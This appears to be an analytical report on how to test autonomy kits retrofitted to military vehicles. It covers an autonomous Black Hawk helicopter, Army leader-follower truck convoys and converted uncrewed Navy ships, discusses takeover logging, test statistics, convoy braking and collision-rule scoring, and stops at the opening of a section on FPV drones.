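In November 2026, the RUC-60 flew a two-hour demonstration after 18 months of joint development. When operators on the ground changed its destination in flight, it worked out a new route, according to *Στις ΗΠΑ το Black Hawk RUC-60 άλλαξε πορεία εν πτήσει και προσγειώθηκε* (Δημητρίου, 2026). It followed the terrain at 300 feet and found obstacles with a long-range lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), according to *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026). As it approached an open field, it measured the slope, detected rocks, ditches and a parked car, and chose a place to land, according to *Безпілотний Black Hawk сам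 пролетів 2 години і сів без пілота* (InternetUA, 2026).

Ryan and Δημητρίου disagree about where this happened. Ryan places it in Tullahoma, Tennessee, based on the company's announcement, while Δημητρίου places it at Redstone Army Airfield in Alabama, based on the Army's. The two airfields are about 47 nautical miles apart, and both writers say operators supervised the helicopter from more than 45 nautical miles away. The two accounts may describe the two ends of one exercise, or separate flights.

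It is also unclear whether anyone was aboard, which matters more for judging the kit than the distance to the ground station. Singsit (2026), in *Pilotless Black Hawk completes autonomous mission in US Army test*, calls the flight pilotless, which could mean an empty cockpit or a pilot who never touched the controls. Ryan calls the helicopter optionally piloted and does not say whether it carried a safety pilot.

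### The work a crew leaves behind

The Black Hawk was originally approved on the assumption that two pilots would handle anything the designers had not automated. An autonomy kit must handle all of this itself unless a safety pilot is aboard to take over when it meets a problem it cannot solve.

Some of these problems leave almost no time to respond. If both engines fail, a helicopter pilot must quickly flatten the pitch of the rotor blades so that air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning during the descent, then use the energy stored in the rotor to soften the landing. Other emergencies begin with a smell of smoke or an odd vibration, and the kit can respond only to what its sensors measure. A remote operator is a weak substitute for a crew in these situations. Ryan reports that operators more than 45 nautical miles away commanded the RUC-60 to hold, but a helicopter with a failing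 tail rotor may not be able to.

The Army has also tried automation as a backup for the crew. The U.S. Army's *Army successfully tests in-flight life-saving system for incapacitated pilots* describes a 2025 test, with pilots aboard a UH-60, that combined a monitor of the pilot's vital signs with software that could fly the helicopter home if the pilot lost consciousness. That software covers one emergency that the crew cannot handle, whereas software in an empty Black Hawk has to cover all the emergencies that the crew used to handle.

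Crews also look out for other aircraft, and even trained people can fail at this, as in the fatal collision between a UH-60L and a passenger jet in January 2025. Near Earth designed its software to detect and avoid traffic as well as obstacles. Ryan describes obstacle avoidance, terrain following and landing-site assessment from the November flights, but does not mention an encounter with another aircraft. Unlike terrain, another aircraft moves while the lidar measures it, and it can close at several hundred feet per second from any direction.

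Judgment is the hardest of the crew's jobs to specify as a requirement. A pilot may refuse to land because people are running towards the tail rotor, or because the soldiers waving from the field look suspicious. The RUC-60 showed that it can choose a safe patch of ground. Testers would also need to test it over fields with no safe patch to see whether it declines to land.

An army might accept a higher loss rate for a cargo helicopter with no one aboard than for a crewed one. But a crash could still harm people on the ground, as well as any casualty being transported. Both the 2022 and 2025 demonstrations rehearsed carrying casualties.

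A safety pilot can hide how often a kit would crash on its own. Suppose a kit develops a dangerous fault once in 1,000 flight hours and a safety pilot recovers from 99 of every 100. The programme would lose one helicopter per 100,000 hours with the pilot aboard, compared with one per 1,000 without. Testers therefore can't learn much about unpiloted flights from the accident record of piloted ones unless they log every takeover and work out, usually by replaying it in a simulator, what would have happened without it.

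### Which flights could have failed?

Unlike a demonstration, which shows that something can happen, a test sets a pass mark beforehand and includes conditions in which the system might well miss it. Several of the Black Hawk flights included some conditions of this kind. The pilots who changed routes for the Marine Corps were probing for weaknesses, and the landing software could well have chosen a bad spot in a field with ditches and a parked car. But the developers published neither pass marks nor the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a successful landing was typical.

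The tests also cover few flight hours. By the statistical rule of three, a two-hour flight without a fault rules out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about one every 40 minutes. Showing that dangerous faults occur less than once in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without one, or 1,500 flights like the November demonstration, all with essentially the same software.

The flights did not test some of the claims. InternetUA reports that the RUC-60 could finish its mission even if an enemy jammed its communications or satellite navigation, because its software runs on board. That is plausible, but Δημητρίου reports that the ground station kept its link to the helicopter at more than 45 nautical miles, which tests the radio and not the helicopter's ability to fly without it. To test the claim, testers have to cut the link and jam the satellite signal, preferably just after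 changing the destination.

An optionally piloted helicopter suits such tests. With a safety pilot aboard and the helicopter high above the ground, testers can reduce an engine to idle, freeze a sensor or cut the link, and leave the controls alone unless the helicopter reaches an agreed limit. Once the kit has passed, they can repeat each fault at a lower height, and only then fly the helicopter with no one aboard. Near Earth plans more flights in 2027.

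Sikorsky has also built a Black Hawk that cannot be tested with a safety pilot aboard. The U-Hawk, a converted UH-60L, has cargo doors and a ramp in place of the cockpit, which increases cargo space by 25 per cent, according to Lockheed Martin (2025). Its testers must either rely on evidence from piloted Black Hawks, which have a different nose and weight distribution, or try each fault for the first time with no one aboard.

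## Self-driving kits for army trucks

Driving a truck in convoy is easier to automate than flying a Black Hawk, partly because a truck in trouble can usually stop. In leader-follower, the function the US Army has pursued most persistently, a soldier also still drives the front vehicle and picks the route and speed, and the trucks behind follow without drivers. Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan helped prompt the work, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023). The Army tried leader-follower kits on its Palletized Load System (PLS), a heavy cargo truck made by Oshkosh, then removed them in 2023 and started again with commercial products.

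### What the kit adds

According to Army Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021), the lead truck leaves a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs" that the followers' sensors pick up. Each follower copies what the leader did at each point on the route and makes few decisions of its own. The followers will not stop at a stop sign or turn left unless the leader does, so the Army kept them off civilian roads.

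To follow the trail, a truck needs drive-by-wire, which lets a computer work the steering, brakes and accelerator by electrical signal. The Army's kit could not operate hydraulic brakes or a hydraulic throttle, so a truck with either would need other changes first. The kit also needs sensors to detect obstacles and the truck ahead, a computer to turn their data into commands, and a radio link between the trucks. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) says the PLS used ordinary commercial radar and lidar with special software for driving off-road.

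These parts can fail in ways that a truck with a driver cannot. For example, if the trail consists of satellite positions, and the leader's receiver is wrong by a metre to the left and the follower's by a metre to the right, the follower drives two metres off the leader's path. A truck 2.5 metres wide on a four-metre-wide track has only 75 centimetres to spare on each side. Testers therefore have to measure the relative error between the two trucks, which can be larger than the error of either receiver.

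Major Benjamin Hormann, who worked on the programme, told Army Times that engineers had used the kit on 21 kinds of vehicle. That shows the kit is adaptable, but test results from one kind of vehicle do not apply to another. A rocket launcher and a loaded cargo truck, for example, have different stopping distances and roll over at different speeds.

### The trials at Fort Polk

The Army had already tried similar technology, an Autonomous Navigation System for ground vehicles, and cancelled it. GAO, the US government's audit office, describes this in *Cancellation of the Army’s Autonomous Navigation System* (2012). Soldiers and company staff later drove more than 55,000 test miles with a Lockheed Martin truck kit, according to Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin autonomous driving system tops 55,000 miles in extended Army testing*.

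The PLS project, Expedient Leader Follower, began in 2017. Oshkosh won a $49 million contract to install an initial 70 kits, with an option for up to 150 (Shephard Media's *Oshkosh to integrate PLS vehicles with autonomous technology*). The kits came from Robotic Research, a Maryland company that won a three-year, $49.7 million contract in 2018, according to Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*. By autumn 2021 the Army had fitted 80 trucks, and 60 of them were with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana. GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks* describes an earlier split of 30 trucks at Fort Polk and 30 at Fort Sill, Oklahoma.

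Accounts of the convoy's length differ. The U.S. Army first planned for up to seven unmanned followers, starting with three that could also carry drivers. Army Times reported that one crewed truck typically led nine others. But Johnson, who commanded the company at Fort Polk, and her co-authors wrote that the company was training with four followers and that nine was a goal for the 2030s. Their figure is the better one, and the difference matters because results from a short convoy may not hold for a long one.

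A yearlong demonstration began in September 2020. Each month the company ran a three- to five-day training mission and gave the engineers feedback. When soldiers asked for grid lines on the cameras they used for remote driving, engineers added them within 90 days. This is a sensible way to develop a kit, but the equipment and software kept changing, so the total mileage covers more than one version.

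That total was at least 2,000 "unmanned" miles, though soldiers rode along. If the Army counted each truck's miles separately, the 60 trucks averaged about 33 miles each. A single long-haul convoy can last 17 hours, covering 510 miles at 30 miles per hour.

Johnson and colleagues nevertheless wrote that four follower trucks had already shown they could drive on any surface and in any conditions "as if every truck had a full crew operating it". The officers were closely involved in the work and gave no failure counts to support this very strong claim. Neither they nor Army Times reported how often soldiers took over, a figure that would be more useful than the mileage.

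The U.S. Army budgeted $5 million in fiscal 2020 for its test command to evaluate safety and performance before a production decision. It also hoped that simulations, once checked against real trials, would reduce later testing, according to the Army's *Robotics Development* (2019).

### Why two trucks are not a convoy

Suppose a lead driver travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) briefly slows by 2 m/s for a pothole. If each follower enlarges the change by 10 per cent, the first slows by 2.2 m/s, the fourth by 2.9 m/s and the ninth, which is the last, by 4.7 m/s (1.1 to the ninth power is about 2.4). If the leader slowed to 8.6 m/s instead, the last truck would stop. In the pothole case, a test with only two trucks would show a difference of just 0.2 m/s, which testers could easily blame on the load or the measuring equipment.

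Delay is one cause of this growth. In a simple model, each follower compares its own speed with that of the truck ahead and, after a delay of τ seconds, accelerates in proportion to the difference:

acceleration at time t + τ = k × (speed of truck ahead − own speed) at time t

The constant k sets how strongly the follower reacts. If the truck ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm with angular frequency ω, the follower's speed varies by this multiple of the variation ahead:

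k / √(k² + ω² − 2kω sin ωτ)

The multiple never exceeds 1 if k × τ is at most one half. With a half-second delay, k can be as high as 1 per second without speed changes growing from truck to truck. At a k of 1.23, a speed change that repeats about every four seconds grows by 10 per cent per truck, but one that repeats every 20 seconds grows by less than 1 per cent. A test with only gradual speed changes would therefore miss the fault, even with ten trucks. The lead driver has to vary the speed at many rhythms, including ones drivers would not normally use.

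Engineers can fix the fault in this model by lowering k. The followers then react more weakly and need longer gaps, which makes the convoy longer and easier for other traffic to enter.

Emergency braking needs separate tests. At 15 m/s, a truck travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay in braking, so two trucks that brake equally hard need at least that gap between them. Trucks with different loads may need more. A truck that slows at 4 m/s² stops in about 28 metres, while a more heavily loaded one that manages only 3 m/s² needs 37.5. If the heavier truck is behind, the gap has to be about 17 metres. Tests with two identical trucks carrying identical loads would underestimate this gap.

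The delays also add up if each truck reacts only to the one ahead. The ninth follower would start braking 4.5 seconds after the leader, having travelled another 67.5 metres at full speed. A radio message from the leader to every truck at once would remove most of that delay, but if an enemy jams the radio, the trucks may have to rely on their own sensors, and the delay would return. Tests therefore need to include emergency stops by a full-length convoy with mixed loads, both with the radio working and with it cut off.

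In a longer convoy, the lead driver's judgement is also a less reliable guide for the trucks behind. With 50-metre gaps, the ninth follower reaches a junction at least 30 seconds after the leader. The junction may no longer be clear by then, so the followers need some way to detect that.

### What road driving leaves out

Civilian self-driving vehicles provide a lot of evidence about sensors and braking, but mostly from easier driving conditions. *The winding path to military autonomous vehicles* (European Security & Defence, 2023) points out that freight depots tend to have orderly traffic and lie close to major highways. The research organisation RAND also objected to using civilian results for the Army, because developers had mainly tested the technology on well-kept roads with standard markings and signs. In RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys*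 (2020), Shawn McKay, who led the study, contrasts those roads with combat conditions, which include open terrain, poor roads and herds of animals.

Leader-follower avoids part of this problem. On an unmarked track, the soldier in the lead truck decides where to drive, and the followers need to know only the leader's path. But each truck deepens the ruts and raises more dust, so the ninth follower drives in worse conditions than the first. Dust can reflect a lidar's beam, so the computer may treat a cloud as an obstacle or lose the truck ahead. The last follower could therefore fail in dust even if the first passes every dust test.

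A vehicle that finds its own way has a harder task than one that follows a leader. In Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*, an Army general named Dean says industry is "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". He adds that even the Army's evaluations took place on trails and unimproved roads, not truly off-road. He was discussing software for combat vehicles, so his comments are little evidence against leader-follower systems, but they apply directly to trucks without a leader.

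Evidence from public roads is least useful where people are trying to stop the truck. On a public road, a self-driving car can usually slow down and stop when it becomes confused, and its developers can count that as a safe result. In an ambush, stopping could get people killed. RAND warned that one follower truck halting at an obstacle could leave the whole convoy vulnerable. If an enemy learns that the trucks always stop for pedestrians, one person in the road is enough to halt them, but trucks that don't stop may run over a civilian. Commanders have to decide in advance what the truck should do. Testers then have to present it with both an enemy and a civilian in the road, because a truck that always stops or never stops could still pass one of the two tests.

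Drivers who don't know that the trucks are linked may also cut in between them. When a car enters the gap, the following truck has to keep a safe distance from the car while still taking its route from the lead truck. If it follows the car instead, it may turn off when the car does. If the truck brakes hard, the trucks behind it may brake harder, as in the pothole example. Testers should put the car between different pairs of trucks, have the car leave at a junction, and repeat the test with the radio jammed.

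### A soldier in every cab

As an interim step, RAND proposed in 2020 to keep a soldier in the driver's seat of each follower truck to watch the road and the automated system. It estimated that this "minimally manned" convoy would put 28 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than an ordinary one. Leader-follower, in which uncrewed trucks follow a crewed one, would cut the number by 37 per cent, and a convoy with no crews by 78 per cent. The minimally manned convoy would therefore provide about three-quarters of the benefit of leader-follower, using technology that McKay considered ready for cities and highways at the time. McKay expected uncrewed followers to need several more years before they could drive even on highways.

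The case for this step is stronger when you count stops for the whole convoy. Suppose each follower needs human help once every 500 miles. With nine followers, the convoy needs help about once every 56 miles, and the chance of at least one stop on a 100-mile trip is about 84 per cent. A soldier in the cab might steer around the obstacle in seconds. With nobody aboard, someone has to drive the truck remotely or walk back to it, possibly under fire. For this reason, the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) concluded that unmanned followers must be more reliable than crewed vehicles.

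The main drawback of RAND's arrangement is that it doesn't let soldiers rest. One purpose of leader-follower was to run trucks around the clock, and Johnson and colleagues said explicitly that the Army was not trying to shrink its truck companies. A soldier who has to watch the road for 17 hours gets no more rest than a driver, and may watch less carefully. The experience of Patriot crews had shown that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. If a soldier takes three seconds to react, a truck moving at 15 m/s travels 45 metres, nearly the whole of a 50-metre gap. RAND's arrangement is a good interim step only if the Army tests whether tired soldiers can take over in time.

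Testing with soldiers in the trucks also produces weaker evidence about how empty trucks would perform than the mileage suggests. Even 2,000 miles without a single takeover would rule out only takeover rates above about one per 670 miles, and the soldiers at Fort Polk were there to work through problems. When a soldier steers around a fallen branch, the Army learns that the truck needed help, but not whether the crew in front could have given it remotely. The takeover also keeps the convoy moving, so nobody practises recovering a stranded truck.

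Testers would learn more from these miles if they logged each time the soldier took over, as they also need to do on piloted Black Hawk flights. They could then repeat the logged situations on a closed range, first with the soldier told to take over only if a collision is close, and then with the cab empty. This would show which situations would have stopped an empty truck.

The Georgetown Security Studies Review described leader-follower technology as already mature and also cited RAND's recommendation for soldiers in the cabs. The claim and the recommendation are compatible, because software can be mature enough to help a driver long before it can replace one. RAND also warned that the Army might face growing pressure to use automated trucks before it had solved their problems, and advised it to prepare honest assessments of their readiness.

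### Starting again with commercial kits

In 2021 the Army still expected to equip six truck companies with leader-follower. Two years later it was paying Oshkosh and Robotic Research to wind down the project and return the trucks to normal. Breaking Defense did not attribute the decision to a failed test. The Army said it would be better to let commercial firms develop the technology and then choose among finished products. That may be the whole explanation, but without the reliability figures, outsiders cannot rule out that disappointing trials contributed.

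The replacement is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, ran the competition under the name Ground Expeditionary Autonomy Retrofit System (GEARS). The unit asked for convoy driving, remote driving and "waypoint navigation", in which a truck follows a preplanned route. DefenseScoop's *DIU issues solicitation for GEARS program to convert older vehicles* reports that the kits had to suit the PLS and be adaptable to other military vehicles.

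In December 2023 Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics won agreements worth $14.8 million to supply four prototypes each. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) describes three phases. In the first, all three firms would give demonstrations. In the second, up to two would go on to formal Army testing with six prototypes each. In the third, the winner would supply 35 more to equip a first unit.

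By February 2025 only Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, formerly Robotic Research, remained. The Army planned to start the second phase of testing that summer, but a delay in passing the defence budget threatened the schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025). Major General Michelle Donahue expected the trucks to raise a truck company's throughput by 50 per cent, a target rather than a test result.

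The Army chose Carnegie Robotics to provide the autonomy for its heavy logistics trucks. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* gives mid-fiscal 2027, or about spring 2027, as the target for prototypes to reach a unit. An earlier Defense Daily report, *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*, gave early fiscal 2028. In June 2026 the Army asked Carnegie Robotics alone to propose terms for a ten-year production contract (SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026)). The Army was therefore preparing to buy in quantity before a unit had the prototypes, though this type of contract lets it order in batches and wait for results.

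The truck has changed along with the kit, from the PLS A1 used in the earlier project to the newer A2, which the Army wants to leave the factory with a "digital backbone" ready for autonomy. A U.S. Army (2025) briefing describes ATV-S as an add-on for trucks that already have by-wire controls. If the steering and brakes accept electronic commands from the start, testers can verify them once as part of the baseline truck and repeat fewer tests when the software changes. The miles driven at Fort Polk are poor evidence for the new combination because they came from an older truck with a different kit, but testers could still use the takeover records to choose which situations to try first.

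The six prototypes per firm in the second phase also limit formal testing to convoys of one leader and five followers. If a speed disturbance grew by 10 per cent with each truck, it would be 1.6 times as large by the fifth follower and 2.4 times as large by the ninth. If the Army still wants nine followers, it needs the larger set of trucks meant for the first unit to test whether they can brake together.

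## Autonomous navigation on converted ships and boats

A ship in trouble cannot stop safely as a truck can, because it will drift, perhaps into another ship's path. It may also be hundreds of miles from a mechanic. Steering is only a small part of the crew's work. The officer on watch and a lookout search for other vessels by eye, ear and radar, and the officer applies the international collision rules (COLREGS) to decide which vessel should give way. Engineers clean filters, tighten leaking joints and restart pumps while the ship is under way. The crew also carries out damage control if a fire breaks out or the hull floods.

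Ship designers assumed that a crew would be aboard to do maintenance. A fuel filter that needs changing every three days causes no trouble on a crewed ship, but it can stop an uncrewed one on the fourth day, even if the navigation software is perfect. Like a helicopter without pilots, a ship without a crew has to handle emergencies that unfold in seconds or minutes, but it also has to run for weeks with nobody aboard to maintain it. Seapower (2023) reported that on the US Navy's uncrewed ships, an automated or partly automated response now has to replace the crew's help with faults. Testing an autonomy retrofit at sea therefore also tests the ship's existing machinery.

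### Two supply ships and a fast transport

In 2018 the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office started Ghost Fleet Overlord, a programme to convert commercial ships to autonomous operation. Its first two ships, Ranger and Nomad, were fast supply vessels about 59 metres long. According to the U.S. Navy (2022), designers installed perception and autonomy systems, automated the ships' machinery and made it more reliable for long missions. The first phase included more than 600 hours of autonomy testing and ended in September 2019 with both ships demonstrating encounters under the collision rules, according to *New Phase of Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Begins* (2019) by NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding and maintenance command.

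Ranger made the first long voyage in 2020, from the Gulf Coast to California. It covered more than 4,700 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km) and sailed autonomously about 97 per cent of the time, according to *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz* (Lopez, 2021). Sailors ashore directed the mission, but Ranger also had a crew aboard, who steered it through the Panama Canal. In an exercise that December, it ran autonomously for more than 130 hours and about 950 nautical miles. Nomad made a similar passage in 2021, covering 4,421 nautical miles, 98 per cent of them autonomously. It also went through the canal under manual control, according to *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (U.S. Navy, 2021).

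The fast transport USNS Apalachicola belongs to an existing class of crewed ships, but it is a less typical retrofit because the Navy added the autonomy before delivery, through a $44 million contract change in 2021, according to Defense Daily. The additions included sensors, an autonomy controller, a machinery control system and changes to make the machinery more reliable. Inside Defense reports that the ship was designed to run for up to 30 days without a crew. Its trials in the summer of 2022 did not test that endurance. The U.S. Navy's *The Future USNS Apalachicola Achieves Milestones with Acceptance Trials* reports that, on a passage of several days from Mobile, Alabama, to Miami, the ship was in autonomous mode about 85 per cent of the time and manoeuvred around ships, sailing boats and small craft in busy coastal waters. L3Harris (2022), which supplied the navigation software, claims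 more than 120 hours of autonomous navigation that complied with the collision rules.

The Navy's announcements of these voyages did not include the number of human interventions, so the percentages are hard to interpret. Nomad's 2 per cent could be a few planned stretches or hundreds of hurried takeovers. The Navy also did not report what the people aboard repaired.

In a later deployment, between August 2023 and January 2024, four ships sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles around the Pacific, almost entirely in autonomous mode, each spending up to 50 days at sea at a time (Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024)). Only one of them, Ranger, was a 2018 conversion. Sea Hunter and Seahawk, which were built to sail uncrewed, carried people only when entering and leaving port. Ranger and a newer Overlord ship, Mariner, had room for people, and a small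 crew came home with them, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy's robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific* (2024). The strongest evidence that machinery could run for weeks without people aboard to repair it therefore came from Sea Hunter and Seahawk, which were not conversions.

### Thirty days without a mechanic

Engine tests on land had a much clearer pass mark. Congress required the Navy to show that engines for a planned class of large uncrewed ships could run unattended. In the first test, a diesel generator ran for 720 hours (30 days) without anyone touching it (NAVSEA, *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone*, 2023). According to NAVSEA, an engine system passed only if it showed no fault that would require maintenance on a 30-day voyage, and six teams eventually completed such a run.

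One 30-day run without a breakdown is still weak evidence of reliability. An engine that breaks down at random once every 30 days on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an engine has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting 30 days, testers would need 29 such runs in a row. A ship also depends on several machines. If it needs four, and each has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 30 days, the chance that all four do is 66 per cent.

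Testing an engine on land doesn't expose it to a ship's rolling, salt spray or seaweed in the cooling water. The test engine is also usually in better condition than a converted ship's engine, which may have run for years under a mechanic's care. Testers could measure how often a converted ship's engine needs attention from the crew by locking the engine-room door on an ordinary crewed voyage and recording each time someone has to open it.

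### The last 88 miles

The software sailed Nomad for 98 per cent of its 4,421 nautical miles, leaving about 88 miles that it did not sail. The Panama Canal, which is about 44 nautical miles long, accounts for roughly half of those. The rest may have been in harbours and heavy traffic, where collisions are most likely. If the ship had met 50 vessels close enough to require a decision, 40 of them in those 88 miles, the software would have handled only 20 per cent of the encounters. The Navy could also raise the percentage of distance sailed by software, without improving the software, by choosing a longer route across empty ocean.

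The autonomous share of a voyage also depends on whether it is measured by distance or time. A voyage that is 98 per cent autonomous by distance is only 94 per cent autonomous by time if the ship travels at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour) in open water and 5 knots over the last 88 miles. The Navy reported distance for Nomad and time for Ranger, so their figures are not directly comparable. Apalachicola's 85 per cent is the lowest of the three, but it may be the best evidence of navigation because that passage included heavy coastal traffic.

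Counting encounters would be more informative. Before a voyage, testers could define an encounter as any case in which another vessel would pass within one nautical mile in the next 20 minutes if neither changed course. For each encounter, they would record when the software detected the other vessel, when it acted, how close the two came and whether a person took over. The main measure would be takeovers per 100 encounters, reported separately for harbour, coast and open sea so that good results in quiet waters would not obscure poor results in harbour. Testers would also need an independent record, such as from an observer aboard or a radar ashore, because the count would otherwise omit any fishing boat that the software never detected.

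By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a takeover would rule out takeover rates above about one in 100. A ship that meets ten vessels a day would take a month to reach 300 encounters. Hired boats could stage them faster, especially the rare and awkward kinds. Testers need to count machinery faults separately, per 1,000 running hours, and record the share that the ship cleared without help.

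The U.S. Coast Guard already recommends some of this record-keeping for civilian ships. Its *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) encourages owners who try autonomous systems on inspected vessels to log hours of use, alarms and maintenance. The guidance is not binding and excludes government vessels such as the Navy's, but the log it describes lacks only encounters and takeovers.

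### One crossing, three turns

After counting the encounters, testers must decide whether the ship handled each one correctly. The 1972 collision rules are hard to use as a marking scheme because they were written for experienced mariners. A vessel that must give way has to act early and make a change large enough for the other vessel to notice, with due regard to good seamanship, but the rules don't define "early" in minutes or "large" in degrees.

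Take a converted ship heading north at 15 knots. A cargo ship to its right is heading west at the same speed, and the two will collide if neither changes course. The converted ship has the other on its starboard (right) side, so it must give way, and should normally avoid crossing ahead. The usual answer is to turn right and pass behind the cargo ship. If the turn is immediate and both ships keep their speed, the closest distance between them is

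range when the turn begins × sin(half the angle of the turn)

The ships are 4.2 nautical miles apart twelve minutes before the collision and 1.4 nautical miles apart four minutes before it. The table gives the closest distance between them for three possible turns by the converted ship, first if the cargo ship keeps its speed and then if it slows to 10 knots just as the converted ship turns.

| Turn by the converted ship | Cargo ship keeps its speed | Cargo ship slows to 10 knots |
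|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees, 12 minutes before | 2.1 nautical miles | 1.9 nautical miles |
| 20 degrees, 12 minutes before | 0.7 nautical miles | 0.15 nautical miles |
| 60 degrees, 4 minutes before | 0.7 nautical miles | 0.6 nautical miles |

If the ships must stay at least half a nautical mile apart, all three turns pass when the cargo ship keeps its speed. A mariner would probably approve only the first. The second is so slight that the cargo ship's officer may not notice it, and the third comes so late that the officer may already have started an evasive turn. When the cargo ship slows, the second turn fails even though the software did the same thing, because the closest distance also depends on how the other ship moves.

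Adding limits on timing and angle would help, but some good decisions would then fail the test. If the water to the right is shallow, for example, the converted ship might do better to slow down than to turn. The rules also allow a vessel to depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

The opposite role is even harder to score. If the cargo ship approaches from the left, the converted ship should at first hold its course and speed. It may act once the cargo ship is clearly failing to give way, and must act once the cargo ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Software that dodged every vessel early would avoid collisions in such a test, but it would break the rule and could turn into the path the cargo ship's officer had planned. In fog, when the vessels cannot see each other, these roles don't apply, so testers have to decide whether a camera counts as seeing. The rules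 also require a lookout by hearing, so the ship needs microphones to detect fog signals.

A workable scoring scheme could automatically fail a run for a few serious errors, such as a collision or an unexplained turn across another ship's bow. Experienced mariners would also score replays without knowing whether a person or software had steered. Human officers should sail the same scenarios, because an exact score means little if good mariners disagree about the right turn. The Navy and L3Harris did not explain how they scored encounters when they announced that the converted ships had followed the rules.

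### The boat accidents off California

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 involved small boats that companies had built to run uncrewed, so they offer a comparison with converted ships but not evidence about them. The first happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, as a support boat towed an uncrewed boat out to a Navy test. An "inadvertent command" started the uncrewed boat's engine, and the boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The support boat's captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention. The Navy paused the activity for a safety review but did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

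Reuters identified the towed boat as a product of BlackSea Technologies and revealed the second accident, in July. One boat stalled during a test, and while officials tried to fix its software, another ran into it. One of the boats was BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and the other was made by a rival, Saronic. Video of the collision shows the moving boat hitting a wave, riding over the front of the stationary one and apparently carrying on, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Reuters reported no injuries in the collision.

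The evidence for what caused the accidents is thin. One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both combined software failures with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. If this account is right, it matters for conversions too, because a retrofit also has to link new software to existing controls. Testers should try to make that link fail, as they would with the interface of an F-16 kit, and check that a boat under tow cannot start its engine, whatever message it receives. A measure based on distance would have missed the June accident because the boat was not navigating by itself at the time.

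After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats, two people told Reuters. The company, which had also supplied Apalachicola's software, defended its product's safety. The Navy office that bought uncrewed vessels came under review, and by September the Navy was moving some of the office's duties elsewhere, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Retools its Unmanned Programs for Speed* (2025). The Navy had dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, on 27 May, before either accident, after an inspector general's investigation of a complaint (U.S. Navy's *Navy Relieves PEO for Unmanned and Small Combatants* (2025)).

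Rebecca Gassler took charge of a new office for autonomous systems in December 2025. Defense Daily's *Navy Looks To Cancel Orca XLUUV And GARC USV Programs* reported that a draft plan for that office proposed cancelling GARC for underperformance. But the Navy was still using the boat in July 2026, when it confirmed GARC's first live-fire exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). Navy Times' *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (2026) reported that the Navy removed Gassler in August and reorganised the work again, citing years of scattered responsibility. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) had described the same problem, based on audit work that ended before the accidents.

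Meanwhile the Navy stopped paying for prototypes like the Overlord ships. Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* that companies would instead qualify for production contracts by completing demonstrations at sea. The plan allowed six days of tests: two for perception, three for collision avoidance and safety scenarios, and one for endurance (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program*). In September 2026 the Navy announced contracts with three firms for 30 medium-sized vessels (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*).

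Saronic's Marauder, one of the winners, went through more than 140 scenarios, according to *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026). Saronic built the ship to sail uncrewed, but the same method would suit a conversion. Counting scenarios is more useful than counting miles, though even passing 140 independent scenarios would rule out only failure rates above about 2 per cent. The one-day endurance test is the weaker part of the plan, because most machinery that fails within a month will still run for a day.

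## Target-tracking modules on remotely piloted drones

The small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia use against each other are called first-person-view (FPV) drones because the pilot, who steers by radio, wears goggles that show the view from the drone's front camera. They explode at the end of a successful flight, so no single drone builds up a test record, whereas a ship that fails a collision-avoidance run can usually repeat it the next day.

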